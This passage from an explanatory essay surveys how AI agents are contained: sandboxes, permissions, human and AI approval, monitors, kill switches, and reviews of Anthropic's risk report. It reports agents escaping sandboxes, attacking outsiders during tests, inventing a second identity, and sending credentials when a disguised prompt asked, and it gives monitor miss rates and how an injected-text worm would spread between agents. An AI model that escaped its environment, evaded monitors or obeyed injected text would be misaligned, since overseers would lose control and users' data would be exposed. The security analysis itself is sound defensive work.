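Isolation limits the harm from a failure whatever its cause. If a password never enters the sandbox, it cannot leak from there, whether through a user's mistake, an attacker's trick or an ingenious idea of the model's. But isolation also makes activity inside the sandbox harder to monitor. Companies that tried Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic answered that the isolation kept that software out as well. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of events afterwards, but concedes that this does not replace live monitoring.

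*Limited permissions* govern what an agent may do with the resources it can reach. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of a gym reservation agent whose permissions specified which part of the booking system it could use but not whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a particular person, action and resource, and never letting an agent pass on more authority than it received. The weakness is that somebody has to work out in advance what the job requires. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent can't do the job, and the easiest fix is to widen them.

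Permissions and isolation matter most when a harmful instruction looks legitimate to the model. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but included a step to send the colleague's login credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The model's safeguards are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented this, however Claude interpreted the task.

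*Human approval* requires an agent to get a person's permission before taking an action. Claude Code originally asked before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, and users approved about 93% of its requests. Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were harmless. Approval also depends on the person understanding the request. A programmer can usually read a command that deletes files, but many office workers can't, so Cowork relies on a fixed boundary instead.

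Anthropic cut the number of permission requests by 84% by giving Claude Code a sandbox within which it could act freely. Experienced users let Claude proceed without approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong. Intervening works only while users can tell that something is going wrong, which becomes harder as the commands grow more complicated or as one person runs several agents at once.

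Anthropic has also handed many approvals to a second AI model. This model blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, so it seldom interrupts the work, but it misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task. If an agent overstepped five times during a job, and the second model had an independent 17% chance of missing each action, the chance of it missing at least one would be about 61%. Anthropic recommends using this check inside a sandbox, not in place of one.

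*Monitoring* leaves an agent free to act and tries to catch misconduct early enough to limit the harm. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, in work connected with Claude Opus 4.6, and ran the monitor ten times on each. The monitor caught eight attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 in only some runs, so the average detection rate on a single run must have been between 23% and 47%. The same article reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

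Monitors also miss activity they are not set up to watch. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on its most advanced models and did not cover every job in which a model used tools. In the expanded system, small programs called classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The classifiers make some use of the access to a model's inner workings that Belrose and Pope emphasised.

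At OpenAI, staff who receive a serious alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, which it was not before the attack on Hugging Face. But at the average pace of the July message board, agents would exchange about 290 messages and files in those 30 minutes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster response that the company introduced for its tests. When a classifier flags a model as trying to escape a test environment or as having unexpectedly found an internet connection, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The system's usefulness depends on how many real attempts it detects and how much legitimate work it interrupts.

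Stopping an agent that is already running somewhere else is harder, because a powerful AI system may be spread over many computers and cannot be shut down by unplugging one of them. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that blocks the credentials an agent needs to keep working. An operator can use it to halt one request, one agent or a company's entire account, but it could not recall an email the agent had already sent.

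### What the UK institute changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to apply these controls to its own tests after agents attacked outsiders during its July exercise. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. On 1 October 2026, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened control over internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, supported the work, which AISI called a first phase.

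Each change addresses something that went wrong in July. The agents had an open connection, the institute's network security raised the first alarm rather than anyone following the test, and some of the instructions had ruled out the intended solution. A monitor watching the run might have stopped Mythos 5 before it invented its second identity.

Restricting internet access may lead the institute to underestimate the models. It had connected its agents to the internet because real attackers have access too, and it wanted to know what the models could do with the same tools. Babcock and colleagues wanted a strong container for such tests, but here a stronger container makes the results less informative. An imitation of the internet would help, but it would have to be very realistic, because Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra often described their surroundings as artificial.

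Australia's government issued similar advice six weeks later. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) tells organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, to limit its permissions and to issue credentials that expire quickly. It also tells them to rehearse emergency shutdowns. OpenAI's kill switch had failed in September, which showed that such rehearsals are worthwhile. TheIT guidance also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's built-in safeguards.

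This guidance does not cover agents in everyday use, for which Australia has separate advice. OpenAI likewise distinguished its new offline environments from the settings where customers use its released models. The distinction is reasonable, because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. But as a result, the strictest measures announced in the autumn of 2026 apply to models in training and testing, not to the personal agents that send people's email and spend their money.

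### Whether a better sandbox would be enough

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, began *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), published at the end of September, with the OpenAI agents that left one another messages through the package service. Each agent had its own sandbox, but the messages changed what the recipients did. Green asked readers to imagine replacing the package service with email, Slack, WhatsApp and shared documents, and the test agents with personal agents such as Muse. The result, he wrote, has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

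A *worm* is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Green's version would be a piece of text that makes an agent obey it and pass it on to other agents. It could spread without breaking any sandbox, because these agents are built to read and send messages. Green noted that OpenAI researchers had published evidence that models will pass on such instructions, but that nobody had yet seen such a worm outside the laboratory.

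After the February exercise, Anthropic staff posted the successful prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as agents remember more between sessions, because a malicious instruction stored in an agent's memory would return each time the agent started.

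How far such a worm would spread depends on how many agents each victim reaches and what share of them obey. Suppose, for illustration, that a hijacked agent's messages reach 50 other agents. If one agent in 1,000 obeys, each victim produces 0.05 new victims on average and the outbreak dies out, but if one in 20 obeys, each produces 2.5 and it grows. Anthropic reports that single attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.7 with planted text succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one benchmark, which is close to the first case. When attackers could adapt their approach over 100 attempts, their success rate rose to between 5% and 6%. An average across many different attacks is also less reassuring when millions of people use copies of the same model, because a text that hijacks one copy will probably hijack many others.

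The opposing view is that most of the failures so far came from poor engineering, which people know how to improve. Anthropic makes the best case for it. Across its three products, Anthropic found that the parts it had written itself had failed, while widely used isolation software that had been tested for years against skilled human attackers had held up. The parts that failed included the faulty filter in Cowork and the code in Claude Code that acted on some of a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed both without having to change the model.

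Other evidence supports this. Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its standard sandbox software. A reader of Schneier's blog argued that people can contain advanced agents during experiments and had simply been using the wrong tools. Green himself observed that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it did not fix a flaw that had been public for weeks.

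But the record of mature software is less reassuring than it looks, because most of its attackers have been human. The virtual machine that GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped was an off-the-shelf product. Anthropic has also acknowledged seeing Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. Firecracker's success suggests that the answer is simpler software rather than merely older software, and that its makers will have to find flaws at least as fast as the models do.

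Stronger isolation would not stop Green's worm, because the worm would travel through channels that users want open. Engineers could still make those channels safer. Anthropic passes the results of its agents' tools through software that can inspect them before the model reads them, and the labels that Garby and colleagues designed can stop a stranger's text from triggering certain actions. These measures make an assistant less useful when its job involves text from strangers. If a supplier emails to move a delivery to Thursday, an assistant that is not allowed to act on outside email has to refer the request to its owner, who may soon approve such requests out of habit.

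Good engineering is therefore more likely to contain an agent in a test environment than a personal assistant. OpenAI could have removed the shared service from its sandboxes and still measured how well its agents attacked their assigned targets, though less conveniently. If Meta cut Muse off from messages sent by other people, users would lose much of what they use it for.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

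These enclosures have known gaps, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, partly because the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly. Anthropic also thought its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in ways the company knew about, or only in certain situations. It was less confident about severe, undetected misalignment that affected all of a model's behaviour, and rated its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to succeed in that case.

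METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

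Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could not check the company's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR says that its conclusions did not change during the process. Still, the reviewers had some reason to be gentle because they needed Anthropic's permission to publish, so their criticism is more credible than their reassurance.

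METR was also judging the risk of catastrophe, so its conclusion is consistent with the real break-ins that Anthropic's models committed in the same year. In the thought experiment's terms, METR found the jailers safe mainly because the captive was not yet capable of doing them catastrophic harm. That reason weakens as models become more capable, and METR had less confidence in the safeguards that would have to replace it.

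A second review, based on much more access to Anthropic's private data, suggests that the margin may already have been shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) considered the danger that AI would greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
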